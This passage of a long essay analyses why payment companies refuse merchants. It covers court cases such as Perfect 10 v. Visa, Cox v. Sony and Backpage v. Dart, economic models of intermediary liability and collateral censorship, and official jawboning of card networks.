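The majority held that processing card payments did not contribute enough to the infringement for Visa to be liable. The websites infringed by copying and displaying the photographs, which they could do without taking payments, and the photographs never passed through the card system. Visa made piracy more profitable, which might lead to more piracy, but the judges considered that link too indirect. They also rejected vicarious liability because Visa could not remove the photographs or close a website, although it could put financial pressure on the site by cutting off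 its payments.

Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, arguing that the card companies took part in every infringing purchase made with their cards because the sales depended on payment. He thought they had enough control over the sales because their own rules let them refuse to process illegal ones. The majority had also suggested that the sites could find other ways to collect money, but Kozinski replied that a court should not guess about this before hearing evidence. The judges were in effect disagreeing about Kraakman's third condition, that a gatekeeper's refusal must stop the wrong.

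A New York court reached a different result in *Gucci v. Frontline* (2010), a trademark case. Gucci sued three companies that had helped a website take card payments for counterfeit Gucci bags. One of them, Durango, found payment services for sellers that other companies considered too risky. Gucci alleged that Durango knew the site sold "replica" goods and advised it to avoid chargebacks by making customers confirm that they understood this. Gucci also alleged that the other two, a processor called Frontline and a bank called Woodforest, had good reason to know what the site was selling.

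Judge Harold Baer allowed the contributory claims to proceed, which meant only that Gucci could try to prove them. If Gucci's account was true, Durango had encouraged the counterfeiting, and the other two had supplied a service the site needed while knowing, or deliberately not finding out, what it sold. The infringement was the sale of bags, and an online shop can't sell many bags without taking cards. The defendants were also much closer to the seller than Visa was to the websites in Perfect 10's case. A processor that reviews a seller's application and handles disputes learns things about the seller that a card network usually doesn't.

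### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) made contributory copyright claims much harder to win. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, for continuing to serve people who shared songs illegally. They had sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Sony said Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

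The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the finding of liability. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company is liable for contributory infringement only if it intends its service to be used to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to prevent it is not enough.

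A general card network has many lawful uses, so a claim like Perfect 10's would now fail unless Visa had actively encouraged the piracy. A court would no longer need to ask whether taking payments materially contributes to infringement. The law firm McGuireWoods thinks the reasoning may protect payment processors as well as internet providers. This makes Douglas's proposed shield less urgent.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the new rule was too narrow. She wrote that it would let an internet provider knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website carries only pirated material, without being liable. By the same reasoning, a card network could knowingly process that website's sales without committing contributory infringement, though the network's own rules would forbid it.

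Payment companies still face other claims, including vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not rule on. A lower court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. That argument is less useful to Visa, which collects a fee on each sale. Visa's better defence is that it can't supervise the websites it serves, an argument that succeeded against Perfect 10.

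A processor that seeks pirates' business could also still be liable for encouraging their infringement. *Cox* did not change trademark law, under which a company can be liable for knowingly continuing to serve a counterfeiter. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) predicts that trademark defendants will ask courts to adopt the narrower copyright rule.

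Thomas also observed that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's wrongdoing, it usually says so. It has done this for gambling payments and sex trafficking.

### The claims against Visa over Pornhub

Federal trafficking law lets victims sue anyone who knowingly profits from taking part in a venture that the person knew, or should have known, engaged in trafficking. Serena Fleites sued under this law in 2021. Sexual videos of her as a child had appeared on Pornhub, and she accused Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, of profiting from them. There are now 33 other plaintiffs. The plaintiffs say Visa blocked its cards on MindGeek's sites only after The New York Times reported on Fleites's experience in December 2020.

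The Los Angeles Times' *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child* (2022) reports that Judge Cormac Carney refused to dismiss some of the claims against Visa in July 2022. He found it foreseeable that children would suffer if Visa kept processing payments while knowing that MindGeek made money from sexual videos of children. But he also wrote, as VICE reported, that the plaintiff, Fleites, had no basis for saying that Visa had directly taken part in the trafficking that harmed her. In September 2025, a different judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed all the claims against Visa. Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the complaint failed to establish that Visa was liable as a direct beneficiary.

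The plaintiffs revised their complaint, and on 9 July 2026 Hsu allowed the federal trafficking claim and a claim under California's unfair competition law to proceed. He found that they had strengthened their allegation that Visa went beyond a routine commercial relationship, according to the Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026). He permanently dismissed a separate claim of civil conspiracy. Payments Dive reports that the plaintiffs accuse Visa of excusing MindGeek from its usual standards because MindGeek brought in so many transactions. If they prove this, Visa will find it hard to argue that it gave MindGeek the same service as it gave everyone else.

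The case fits Kraakman's conditions better than most. The harm is grave, the people who upload such videos can be hard to trace, and the victims have no contract with Visa that could protect them. The difficult question is what Visa knew. A payment record does not show the age of a person in a video, but the plaintiffs say Visa had other information about MindGeek and chose to keep processing its payments. Hsu has not decided whether that is true. Visa faces 14 related cases.

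## Why payment companies refuse more customers than the law requires

A single customer can cost a payment company a lot of money, as Visa has found with MindGeek. The company can't tell in advance which customer will cause the next lawsuit or scandal, so it may, without being ordered to, turn away everyone who looks similar, including many who have broken no law. It earns so little from most customers that even a small chance of a large loss can make them not worth keeping.

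### Kreimer's argument

In *Censorship by Proxy*, Kreimer (2006) examines how governments use internet companies to suppress speech when they can't easily reach the speaker. Most of his examples are internet providers and search engines, but he also includes companies that block payments to websites. He argues that these companies will suppress a good deal of lawful speech even when a government asks them to stop only the unlawful kind.

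His argument starts with ordinary mistakes. An internet provider may mistake a family photo album for child pornography, or a parody for a copyright violation. Courts make mistakes too, but a court hears the accused first, and a higher court can correct it. A private company offers no such safeguards and mainly wants to avoid a penalty. It also usually decides out of public view. A comics publisher whose sales fail with code 05, "do not honour", may never learn that a bank has judged its books or get a chance to defend them.

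If it costs a lot to tell lawful customers from unlawful ones, a payment company may refuse everyone who looks doubtful. Kreimer writes that it is "almost always cheaper to drop a marginal website than to employ counsel". He adds that a cautious company will drop a customer as insurance even when the expected gain and loss are equal.

Payment companies also can't remove only the offending material themselves. A publisher threatened with prosecution can cut the page and keep selling the rest of the book, but a card company has to refuse the publisher or make somebody else remove the title. Similarly, when Pennsylvania told internet providers to block about 400 web addresses that it said carried child pornography, they also blocked around 1.2 million innocent websites, according to a 2004 court decision that Kreimer cites.

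Customers then start to censor themselves. A shop that depends on one provider will drop doubtful products before anybody complains, if that is cheaper than finding a more tolerant provider. In 2004, PayPal announced fines of up to $500 for users who broke its rules on adult content, prescription drugs and gambling. A comics seller reading this might well have removed titles that the rules did not cover. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of a refusal when a shop never lists a book.

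Few companies contest a demand on a customer's behalf. Internet providers complied with all but one of Pennsylvania's demands without waiting for a court order. Diebold used weak copyright claims to suppress documents about flaws in its voting machines, and only one of dozens of providers resisted. In the Netherlands, a researcher sent ten providers a baseless complaint about a text, and seven quickly took the text down.

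Later evidence on websites supports this. Keller's *Internet Platforms* describes research from Berkeley and Columbia in which some smaller companies said they granted every removal request to avoid legal risk. The same researchers found that 28 percent of the copyright requests sent to Google's search engine rested on debatable claims. Another 4.2 percent were plainly wrong because the sender did not own the work. These are percentages of requests received, and Google rejects some of the bad ones.

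Payment companies may be somewhat more careful about closing accounts than search engines are about removing links, because a processor loses the fees from a closed account and a search engine loses almost nothing. But the fees from a small seller give a processor little reason to hesitate.

### The refusal threshold

Suppose a payment company makes a yearly profit of m from a customer. There is a probability p that the customer will bring a penalty that year, and the penalty would cost L. If the company does not investigate, it keeps the customer only if:

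m > pL

The highest risk the company will accept is therefore m/L. In a hypothetical case where m is $500 and L is $100,000, the company drops any customer whose risk is above 0.5 percent. A customer worth $500 is not necessarily tiny. If the firms on the seller's side keep 46 cents of every $100, as in the earlier example, they need about $109,000 of sales to collect $500, even before deducting their own costs.

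Suppose a company has 1,000 such applicants, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a penalty within a year. It would earn $500,000 from them and expect to lose $1 million, so it refuses them all. About 990 of them would have caused no penalty that year.

The company could investigate instead. Suppose a lawyer charging $400 an hour can determine for certain, in five hours, whether a customer would bring a penalty. The $2,000 fee equals four years' profit from the small customer, so investigating is never worth the cost, whatever the risk.

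It can pay for a customer worth $50,000 a year, even one with a 60 percent chance of bringing a penalty:

- Keeping the customer without checking yields $50,000 − $60,000, an expected loss of $10,000.
- Refusing the customer yields nothing.
- Investigating yields a 40 percent chance of keeping $50,000, minus the $2,000 cost, or $18,000.

For this larger customer, investigating is the best choice at any risk between 4 and 96 percent. Below 4 percent, the company keeps the customer without checking and saves the $2,000. So a small seller with a 1 percent risk loses its account even though a large seller with a 3 percent risk keeps its account.

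The price of an investigation strongly affects when the company refuses a customer without checking. If an equally reliable investigation cost $50, the company would refuse the small customer without checking only when the risk was above 90 percent, rather than above 0.5 percent. This favors cheap automated screening, provided that it is accurate.

Investigation helps less when the company fears something other than breaking the law. L can include bad publicity, lawyers' fees or trouble with a regulator. A lawyer can confirm that the publisher's comics are legal but can't promise that no newspaper will attack the card company for handling the sales. If bad publicity is the main worry, proof that the comics are legal barely lowers p, and the company may refuse even a large, lawful seller.

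### Collateral censorship

Collateral censorship occurs when an intermediary suppresses another person's lawful speech to protect itself from a penalty. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, cites uses of the term from the 1990s, but the worry is older. Tushnet (2008), in *Power Without Responsibility*, quotes a 1959 Supreme Court decision. The court reasoned that if the state could punish a bookseller for selling an obscene book whose contents he didn't know, he would sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books as well.

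Any penalty for speech makes speakers cautious. According to Wu, collateral censorship is distinctive because an intermediary suppresses more speech than the speaker would. The intermediary does not share all of the speaker's benefits from the speech, and it may face risks that the speaker does not.

Suppose the comics publisher makes $15,000 a year from a controversial series, its processor earns $500, and each would lose $100,000 if a court found the series illegal. The publisher comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of such a ruling is below 15 percent, but the processor does so only if the chance is below 0.5 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, the processor would refuse to handle the sales even though the publisher would take the risk. The publisher may also have non-financial reasons to continue, such as believing in the series.

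The usual remedy is to make the intermediary immune from liability for what other people say. Wu would withhold immunity when the supposed intermediary is really the speaker, such as a blogger who repeats a rumour. He would also withhold it when the liability makes sense only for an intermediary, as when an internet provider promises to scan a customer's email for viruses and fails to do it.

A payment company that breaks its own promise to a seller fits the second exception easily, but laws that require payment companies to police their customers fit it less well. The American gambling law, for example, applies specifically to payment companies, yet it still gives them a reason to block lawful bets.

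### Grimmelmann and Zhang's model

The formula m > pL describes what is best for the company. To judge whether the company refuses too many customers, we also need to know what those customers are worth to everyone else. Grimmelmann and Zhang (2023) include this value in *An Economic Model of Online Intermediary Liability*. Their model is for platforms that host users' posts, but it can be applied to payments without much difficulty.

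In their model, the platform knows only the probability that a post is harmful, but it can pay to investigate and find out for certain. Posts also have externalities, which are benefits and harms to people other than the platform. A useful post is worth more to society than the platform earns from it, and a harmful one injures a third party.

Activities other than speech can also benefit others. Grimmelmann and Zhang point out that Airbnb captures only part of what hosts and guests gain from a rental. Likewise, a processor collects a few hundred dollars from a shop that may support a family.

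Serving a customer produces a total yearly benefit s, of which the company receives m. With probability p, the customer is bad and causes harm h. If the company doesn't investigate, society does best when it keeps the customers for whom s > ph. But a company that must pay for all the harm keeps only those for whom m > ph. Since m is smaller than s, it refuses some customers even though serving them would be better for society.

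In the earlier example of the small seller, the company earns $500 from the seller, the total benefit is $20,000, the possible harm is $100,000 and an investigation costs $2,000. It would be best for society if the company kept the seller without checking when the risk is below 2.5 percent, investigated when it is between 2.5 and 90 percent, and refused the seller when it is above 90 percent. The table compares this with what the company would do under different laws, assuming that legal liability is its only concern.

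| Rule | What the company does with small sellers |
|---|---|
| Best for society | Keeps those below 2.5 percent, investigates up to 90 percent, refuses the rest |
| Immunity | Keeps them all |
| Strict liability | Keeps those below 0.5 percent, refuses the rest |
| Negligence, with the line at 2.5 percent | Keeps those below 2.5 percent, refuses the rest |
| Liability on notice | Keeps them until somebody complains |

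A company with immunity never pays for harm its customers cause, so in this example it keeps too many bad sellers. It can also refuse too many good ones, because it ignores the benefits to others as well as the harms. It has no reason to serve a lawful shop whose account costs more to run than it brings in, even if the neighbourhood depends on that shop.

Strict liability makes the company pay for all the harm, however careful it was. In the model this always leads to too many refusals, because a platform collects only a small part of the benefit. Economists often favour strict liability for a factory, which collects close to the full value of what it makes.

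Under a negligence rule, a payment company is liable only for customers whose risk was above some threshold. It can keep customers below the threshold without risking liability, which is an improvement on strict liability. Above the threshold, it has the same incentives as under strict liability, so it still refuses small sellers whom it ought to investigate. The rule also depends on a regulator or court setting the threshold correctly, because negligence works like strict liability if the threshold is too low and like immunity if it is too high.

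Liability on notice starts when somebody complains. This ought to help, because victims often know more than the company and can investigate, but people can also complain without investigating. Grimmelmann and Zhang show that if everybody complains about everything, the complaints carry no information and the company is back under strict liability. Even a complaint with little credibility is enough for the processor to drop the small seller. If 99 out of 100 complaints are false, a complaint still means a 1 percent risk, which is twice the processor's threshold.

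The model assumes that courts eventually get the facts right and that riskier customers are less profitable. The second assumption is doubtful in payments, where a risky seller may pay higher fees. Grimmelmann and Zhang acknowledge that profit and risk can rise together. When they do, a company may refuse harmless small sellers and keep a dangerous large one. Similarly, the plaintiffs in the Pornhub case allege that Visa excused MindGeek from its usual standards because of the business it brought in.

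### Paying more or going elsewhere

Many of these refusals should not happen if Ronald Coase's argument about bargaining holds. At a 1 percent risk, the processor expects to lose $1,000 a year on the small seller and earns only $500. But the seller makes $15,000 from the series, so it could pay the processor an extra $600, and both would be better off than if the processor closed the account. If the processor still refused, a competitor could take the seller on at the higher price.

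Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner made this argument about internet providers. They expected providers to charge risky users more and thought a subsidy could address any remaining harm. Kreimer doubts that a government would ever adopt such a precisely balanced subsidy, an idea he says has "a quaint counterfactual charm".

One of his objections is that many internet companies have no way to collect the extra money. Google does not charge the websites in its search results, so it is unlikely to ask a risky one for a fee instead of removing it. This objection is weaker for payment companies, which already charge sellers for every transaction. Some of them, like the processor that took on Gab, specialise in customers that others refuse.

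His other objections apply better to payments. The first is that a company pricing risk can usually see only a customer's category. Suppose a processor has equal numbers of careful sellers, with a 0.5 percent risk, and careless ones, with a 3.5 percent risk, and can't tell them apart. The average expected penalty is $2,000, so it charges everyone that much, which is four times the careful sellers' own expected penalty. If the careful sellers leave, only the careless ones remain, and the price rises to $3,500. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can lead the processor to abandon the whole category.

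Higher prices would also burden some speakers more than others. Kreimer observes that gay liberation websites are more likely to face obscenity charges than websites about colonial American recipes, so they would pay more for the same service. Opponents of these websites could raise the price further by repeatedly suing the companies that serve them.

Some risks have no workable price. A publisher may be willing to go to prison for a book, but that willingness doesn't give it the money to compensate its bank's executives for facing the same risk, and nobody sells insurance against a criminal conviction. A publisher with few assets may also care less about a $100,000 judgment than its processor does, because it can go bankrupt.

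Bargaining is harder still when the objection comes from further up the payment chain. The publisher has no contract with Visa or Mastercard, so it would have to persuade its facilitator to negotiate with the acquirer, and the acquirer to negotiate with the network. Each might want compensation. If each faces a 1 percent chance per year of losing $100,000, the three together need $3,000 a year to cover their expected losses, including the fees they already earn. The publisher also has to find out who objected, which is difficult when the decline code is uninformative.

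Changing providers helps a seller only if another provider will accept it. Kreimer thought a website blocked by PayPal and all three major card companies would probably not survive commercially, even if another payment system were available in theory. The Coasian reply is therefore fairly good when a single processor has dropped a seller, but poor when the card networks have barred it.

### Refusals that reflect real losses

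Payment companies lose money to fraud and chargebacks, so they would refuse some customers even if they faced no legal risk.

A travel agency might sell $1 million worth of holidays a year, months before the customers leave. At 46 cents per $100, the seller's side of the payment chain earns $4,600. If the agency collapses while it owes customers $500,000 worth of trips, the acquirer has to cover the chargebacks. A 1 percent annual chance of collapse makes the expected loss $5,000 a year, which is more than the fees, so an acquirer has a reason to turn the agency down that has nothing to do with censorship.

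The same inequality, m > pL, applies to both the travel agency and the comics publisher, so a company's refusal of a whole category of sellers isn't enough to establish its motive. The category may have a lot of fraud. Companies also have a decent reason not to explain their refusals in detail, because the details can show a thief how to pass the next check.

If chargebacks are the problem, the agency can leave a deposit with the acquirer, or the acquirer can hold the money until the customers have travelled. Either would remove most of the risk, so a company that still refuses a seller with a full deposit and few past chargebacks probably has another reason. It may be worried about the law or its reputation, or it may not think the account is worth the paperwork.

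Even a justified fear of fraud can lead to too many refusals. The acquirer compares its expected loss with its own $4,600. It does not count what the agency's owner and customers lose when an honest business can't take cards.

### Moving the threshold

A legislature that wants payment companies to refuse fewer lawful customers could reduce the penalty for serving bad customers, make good customers easier to identify, or penalise wrongful refusals.

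**Immunity** lowers L. Suppose $80,000 of the $100,000 is legal liability and the rest is chargebacks and bad publicity. Removing the liability would raise the small seller's threshold from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, but the company would still have a reason to refuse many lawful sellers.

If payment companies are immune, victims can't sue what may be the only defendant with money. Grimmelmann and Zhang summarise an economic model by Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier in which immunity is best when sellers can pay for the harm they do, and platforms should bear liability when sellers can't. By this reasoning, immunity makes more sense for payments to an established publisher than to an anonymous website.

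A smaller step is to limit what a court can order. Tushnet suggests that courts could order internet companies to remove illegal material without making them pay damages. If a similar rule cut a processor's total exposure to $5,000, its threshold would rise to 10 percent. Victims could still get the payments stopped but would receive no compensation from the processor.

A company that would lose its legal immunity by screening may be better off not checking anything. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for its users' defamatory posts because it moderated them, whereas an earlier court had protected a service that did not moderate. Congress removed this problem for websites in 1996, but a law that made payment companies liable only if they screened their customers would recreate it.

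**Notice and appeal** can give the company better information, because the seller usually knows its own business best and has the most to lose. If the publisher pays a lawyer $2,000 to review its books and the processor trusts the lawyer's report, the processor spends only $50 in staff time to read it, instead of $2,000 on its own investigation. By the earlier calculation, the processor would then keep almost any honest small seller.

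An appeal procedure only helps sellers who use it. American copyright law lets people object when a website removes their material, but Tushnet cites a survey of 47,000 cases in which fewer than 0.009 percent did so, or four people at most. A shop that has lost its card payments has a stronger reason to appeal than somebody who has lost a video, but it also has less time, because it still has to pay rent while it waits. Keeping the account open during the appeal would help honest shops but give dishonest ones longer to collect money and disappear.

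The law could also require more from people who complain. Tushnet proposes that they submit evidence, perhaps to an arbitrator, rather than just an accusation. She compares this to the system for domain name disputes, which has settled thousands of cases cheaply. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives priority to complaints from "trusted flaggers", approved organisations that must be accurate and objective. Such requirements make complaints more informative, but they also make it harder for victims with little money or proof to complain.

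**A duty to serve** puts a price on refusal. At present, turning away a lawful customer usually costs a payment company only the profit it would have made. Suppose it also had to pay a penalty W whenever it refused a customer who turned out to be lawful. Refusal would then cost it (1 − p)W on average. Take the small seller again, with a 5 percent risk, a W of $10,000 and the original $2,000 investigation:

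- Keeping the seller without checking costs the company $4,500 on average.
- Refusing the seller costs $9,500.
- Investigating costs $1,525.

The company, which would never have investigated before, now does so when the risk is between about 2 and 81 percent. It refuses without checking only when the risk is higher. Of the three remedies, this one reduces careless refusals most directly.

A duty to serve would also be expensive. The company loses money on the seller whatever it does, and 1,000 such sellers would cost it about $1.5 million a year. It can recover the money by charging other customers more, or it can leave the business. Grimmelmann and Zhang warn that a duty to carry everything can make a platform so unprofitable that it closes. Limiting the duty to lawful content reduces that danger, but somebody then has to decide what is lawful. The duty would also need an exception for fraud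 and credit risk. Companies would use a broad exception as an excuse to refuse customers, but under a narrow one, fraudsters would threaten to sue whenever a bank closed their accounts.

A legislature could combine a duty to serve with immunity, so that a company would not face one penalty for keeping a doubtful customer and another for refusing it. Telephone companies have traditionally worked in roughly this way, since they may not choose customers based on what those customers say and are generally not liable for it. Tushnet argues that internet companies have had a better deal, because American law protects them from liability for users' speech and still lets them suppress it. She would consider limiting their power over users in return for the protection.

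Giving intermediaries complete immunity while banning them from discriminating would leave governments to pursue wrongdoers themselves, which is difficult when the wrongdoer is abroad, such as an unlicensed casino in Antigua. Tushnet doubts that legislators would accept this, because using intermediaries to police objectionable content is too popular.

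## How officials and campaigners obtain refusals without a law

A legislature that wants payment companies to drop a kind of customer has to pass a law, which those customers can challenge in court. An official can avoid both steps by writing to the companies. This is jawboning, informal pressure by officials on a private firm without a binding order. Private campaigners can sometimes get the same refusal by threatening a company's reputation.

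### How jawboning works

Suppose a state official who licenses payment companies dislikes the comics publisher's books. She writes to the publisher's processor, says the books harm children, and asks what the company plans to do. She hasn't ordered anything, but the publisher's account earns the processor too little to justify even a small risk of trouble with a regulator. The processor closes the account, whether or not it agrees with her about the comics.

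The publisher now has nobody obvious to sue. The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, restricts the government, not private companies, and the processor's contract probably lets it close accounts. The official can say she only gave her opinion. A judge has no order to review, and the publisher may never learn about the letter.

*Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) reports that staff working for American lawmakers pressed Visa and Mastercard in 2010 to stop donations to WikiLeaks. No court had ordered this or found WikiLeaks guilty of a crime. Its founder, Julian Assange, said the blockade cost it 95 percent of its revenue.

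Banks are especially easy to pressure because supervisors examine and rate them. Reason's *Bankers Scouring Porn Sites. Payment Processors Punishing Journalists* explains that these ratings have considered "reputational risk", the danger that a bank's customers will give it a bad name. A low rating brings more scrutiny, so a hint that a customer is disreputable can be enough to make a bank refuse them service.

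### Hard and soft censorship

Bambauer (2012), in *Orwell's Armchair*, defines censorship as a government preventing communication between a willing speaker and a willing listener, rather than punishing it afterwards. He uses the word neutrally, so it covers both seizing child pornography and blocking a trade union's website. He lists five ways a government can censor the internet.

| Strategy | What the government does | Example |
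|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Runs the network and blocks material itself | A Virginia county filters pornography from its free public Wi-Fi |
| Deputising intermediaries | Orders private firms to block material | Bills in Congress would have made internet companies block pirate websites |
| Pretext | Uses a law written for another purpose | Kentucky seized 141 domain names of gambling sites |
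| Payment | Funds institutions that agree to filter | Schools must filter to get discounted internet access |
| Persuasion | Asks, shames or threatens | New York's attorney general pressed internet providers over child pornography in Usenet discussion groups |

"Payment" here means public funding, not card payments. Jawboning is a form of persuasion, and it can remove a lot of lawful speech. In the New York example, all the state's major internet providers responded by dropping Usenet.

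Bambauer calls the first two strategies hard censorship and the other three soft. He argues that if a government is going to censor, it should use hard censorship, through a narrow statute. People can read a statute, challenge it in court and vote against the politicians who passed it. With persuasion, they may not know that an official was involved.

He also objects that officials can use persuasion to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban, and that they can use it selectively. The American government, for example, did not try to stop The New York Times from publishing the cables that WikiLeaks had leaked. Such pressure also makes it harder for American diplomats to promote free expression abroad. And a private deal tends to leave out protections, such as a right to appeal, that a bill's opponents often manage to add.

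Officials also have a legitimate need to talk to companies. Few people would want a police officer to wait for a new statute before warning a bank that a customer is defrauding pensioners. Bambauer accepts that persuasion varies from harmless advice to open threats, and he worries more as the threats get stronger and the firms involved cover more of the market. Payments are a bad case by the measure of market coverage, because Visa and Mastercard handle so much of the business.

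In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin explains why officials have come to rely on payment intermediaries. He contrasts laws that punish speakers and publishers with newer methods aimed at the owners of digital infrastructure, including payment systems. A government that prosecutes a publisher has to prove its case first, but if it gets a payment company to act instead, the publisher loses its income before any judge has reviewed the book.

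### The agreement on piracy and counterfeits

Bridy describes in detail how American officials obtained a payment rule that Congress had not passed. Copyright and trademark owners first tried the courts, but Perfect 10 lost to Visa in 2007 and the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal. They then lobbied for the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act, a 2010 bill that would have made payment companies stop Americans' payments to foreign pirate sites, but it did not become law.

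Meanwhile, a new White House office, the Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator, was urging payment companies and other intermediaries to help voluntarily. American Express, Discover, Mastercard, PayPal and Visa endorsed a set of "best practices" dated 16 May 2011. Five months later, members of the House of Representatives introduced the better-known Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), which would have imposed much the same duty on payment companies. Its opponents objected mainly to its rules on domain names. After huge online protests, Congress dropped it in January 2012, the same month the payment companies' programme began.

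SOPA's failure therefore can't be why the companies signed. Bridy infers that they signed partly because they had seen from the 2010 bill what Congress might impose. She calls the result "regulation by arm-twisting". The coordinator's office publicly took credit for the agreement but at first withheld more than 60 documents about the negotiations. Mel Watt, a Democratic congressman, later said that the debate over SOPA had made some companies more willing to negotiate such agreements.

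Not every company had to be pressured. Mastercard testified in favour of SOPA and said it already worked closely with copyright and trademark owners. American Express, Discover and PayPal opposed the bill. The agreement may have been a concession for those three companies but convenient for Mastercard, whose rules already banned illegal sales.

The agreement is not legally binding, but it sets out a procedure:

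1. A copyright or trademark owner files a complaint through a website run by the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a trade group. The complaint must identify the goods, show that the site takes the payment company's cards, and prove ownership. The owner must also attach a warning it sent to the site or state that, as far as it knows, the site has no licence.
2. The coalition checks the complaint, and somebody then tries to buy from the site with a card that is set to decline. The failed payment reveals which merchant account the site uses.
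3. The seller's acquirer investigates if the complaint concerns Visa or Mastercard. PayPal and American Express deal with sellers directly, so they investigate for themselves.
4. The seller has to produce "credible evidence" that its sales are lawful.
5. If the seller can't do so and keeps selling the goods, the acquirer or payment company stops serving it for customers with American accounts.

The brand therefore cheaply does the detection that card networks are bad at. Coalition members paid $6,000 a year, plus a fee for setup and maintenance, and could file up to 25 complaints a month. For a brand that filed all 25 every month, the annual fee worked out to $20 per complaint. By 2013 the coalition counted more than 2,100 terminated merchant accounts.

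Bridy's main objection is that the process is unfair to sellers. In an American court, the rights owner would have to prove infringement, but under the agreement the seller has to disprove it. A seller that loses can ask for a "prompt review", but the company that cut it off conducts the review, and the seller can stay cut off while it waits. As of October 2012, no seller had disputed a complaint. That may mean the complaints were accurate, since a counterfeiter has little defence, or that sellers saw no point in appealing.

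Under the agreement, if a payment company finds a seller's evidence credible, it may ask the brand to cover the payment company's legal costs and any damages if the seller sues. Bridy reads this as letting the company cut off a seller it believes to be innocent, at the brand's expense. The company would still lose the seller's fees, but a luxury brand is usually a much more valuable customer than the shop it is complaining about.

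### Foreign sellers and American law

The agreement appealed to American copyright owners largely because it reached websites abroad. They had already seen what a payment ban could do to AllofMP3, a Russian website that sold songs for 10 to 20 cents each when Apple charged 99 cents. A Russian court accepted that the site was legal in Russia because it paid part of its revenue to a royalty society there. American record companies sued the site in New York for $1.65 trillion, but it refused to recognise the New York court's authority.

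The recording industry had more success with Visa and Mastercard, which agreed in 2006 to stop handling the site's payments. The ban also covered Russian customers, so the two networks were in effect applying American copyright law to sales between Russians. The site won a Russian lawsuit over the ban in 2007, but by then Russia had changed its law under American trade pressure and the site was closing.

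The narrower 2011 agreement cuts a seller off only from customers with American accounts, so a site like AllofMP3 could go on selling to Russians. Visa applies a similar principle elsewhere, requiring a seller to obey the law of the customer's country as well as its own. Bridy finds this reasonable and gives the analogy of a cannabis seller in Amsterdam, who may serve an American tourist but may not post the drug to Albany. The harder problem is that no court decides whether the sale breaks American law.

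Officials have used the same approach for other goods. According to the EFF, payment companies stopped handling online cigarette sales in 2005 under a "voluntary" agreement with law enforcement authorities, although such sales were legal. In 2012 a committee of the European Parliament called for objective rules on when card companies may refuse a seller.

### Backpage v. Dart

A company that loses its card payments this way can sometimes sue the official responsible. In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, wrote to Visa and Mastercard telling them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy advertisements on Backpage, a classified-advertising website popular with sex workers. He had no authority over either company, and had earlier sued Craigslist, a similar site, and lost. But his letter mentioned the federal law on money laundering and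 asked each company to name someone he could deal with. Within days, both had cut off Backpage, which American Express had already left.

Backpage sued Dart. A trial judge refused to intervene, but a federal appeals court ruled for the website in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015). Judge Richard Posner wrote that a sheriff may criticise a business as harshly as he likes, but may not threaten to use government power to shut down its speech. Dart's lack of power to carry out the threat made no difference, because he wrote the letter to sound as though he had it.

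Visa said it had not felt threatened. Posner gave this little weight because a large company was unlikely to admit it was afraid of a sheriff. He relied instead on the timing and on messages from Dart's staff. One staff member had told Visa that the tone of an upcoming press conference would depend on whether the company dropped Backpage. Posner also rejected the argument that all the advertisements were illegal, because nobody had proved it.

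The court ordered Dart to stop and to send a copy of its order to the card companies. Backpage had not sued Visa or Mastercard, so the court did not order them to take Backpage back, and winning the case did not restore the payments.

Federal authorities seized Backpage in 2018 and prosecuted the people who ran it. This suggests Dart had reason to suspect the site. It also shows that the government could act against the site directly, in a criminal court where the defendants could answer the charges.

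### What a plaintiff has to prove

The Supreme Court decided two cases about jawboning in 2024. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association accused New York's top financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers and banks to drop it. She had written to them, urging them to consider the reputational risk of dealing with gun groups. The NRA also alleged that she had privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

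The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. The test is whether an official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts look at the official's words and tone, her power over the company, how the company took the message, and whether she mentioned consequences. But in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

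In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts, mainly about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an injunction, and it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. To have standing, a plaintiff must link a particular restriction to a particular official's pressure and show that the same thing is likely to happen again. The platforms had moderated similar posts for their own reasons, in some cases before the officials contacted them.

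Backpage could meet tests like these because it had one letter from one official, followed within days by two refusals. Most sellers will not have such evidence. The payment company usually has its own reasons to refuse, such as chargebacks or bad publicity, so an official can argue that it would have dropped the seller anyway. The company knows what happened but is a reluctant witness because it still has to deal with the regulator. American law also forbids a bank to tell a customer that the bank has reported them to the authorities as suspicious.

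### Private campaigns

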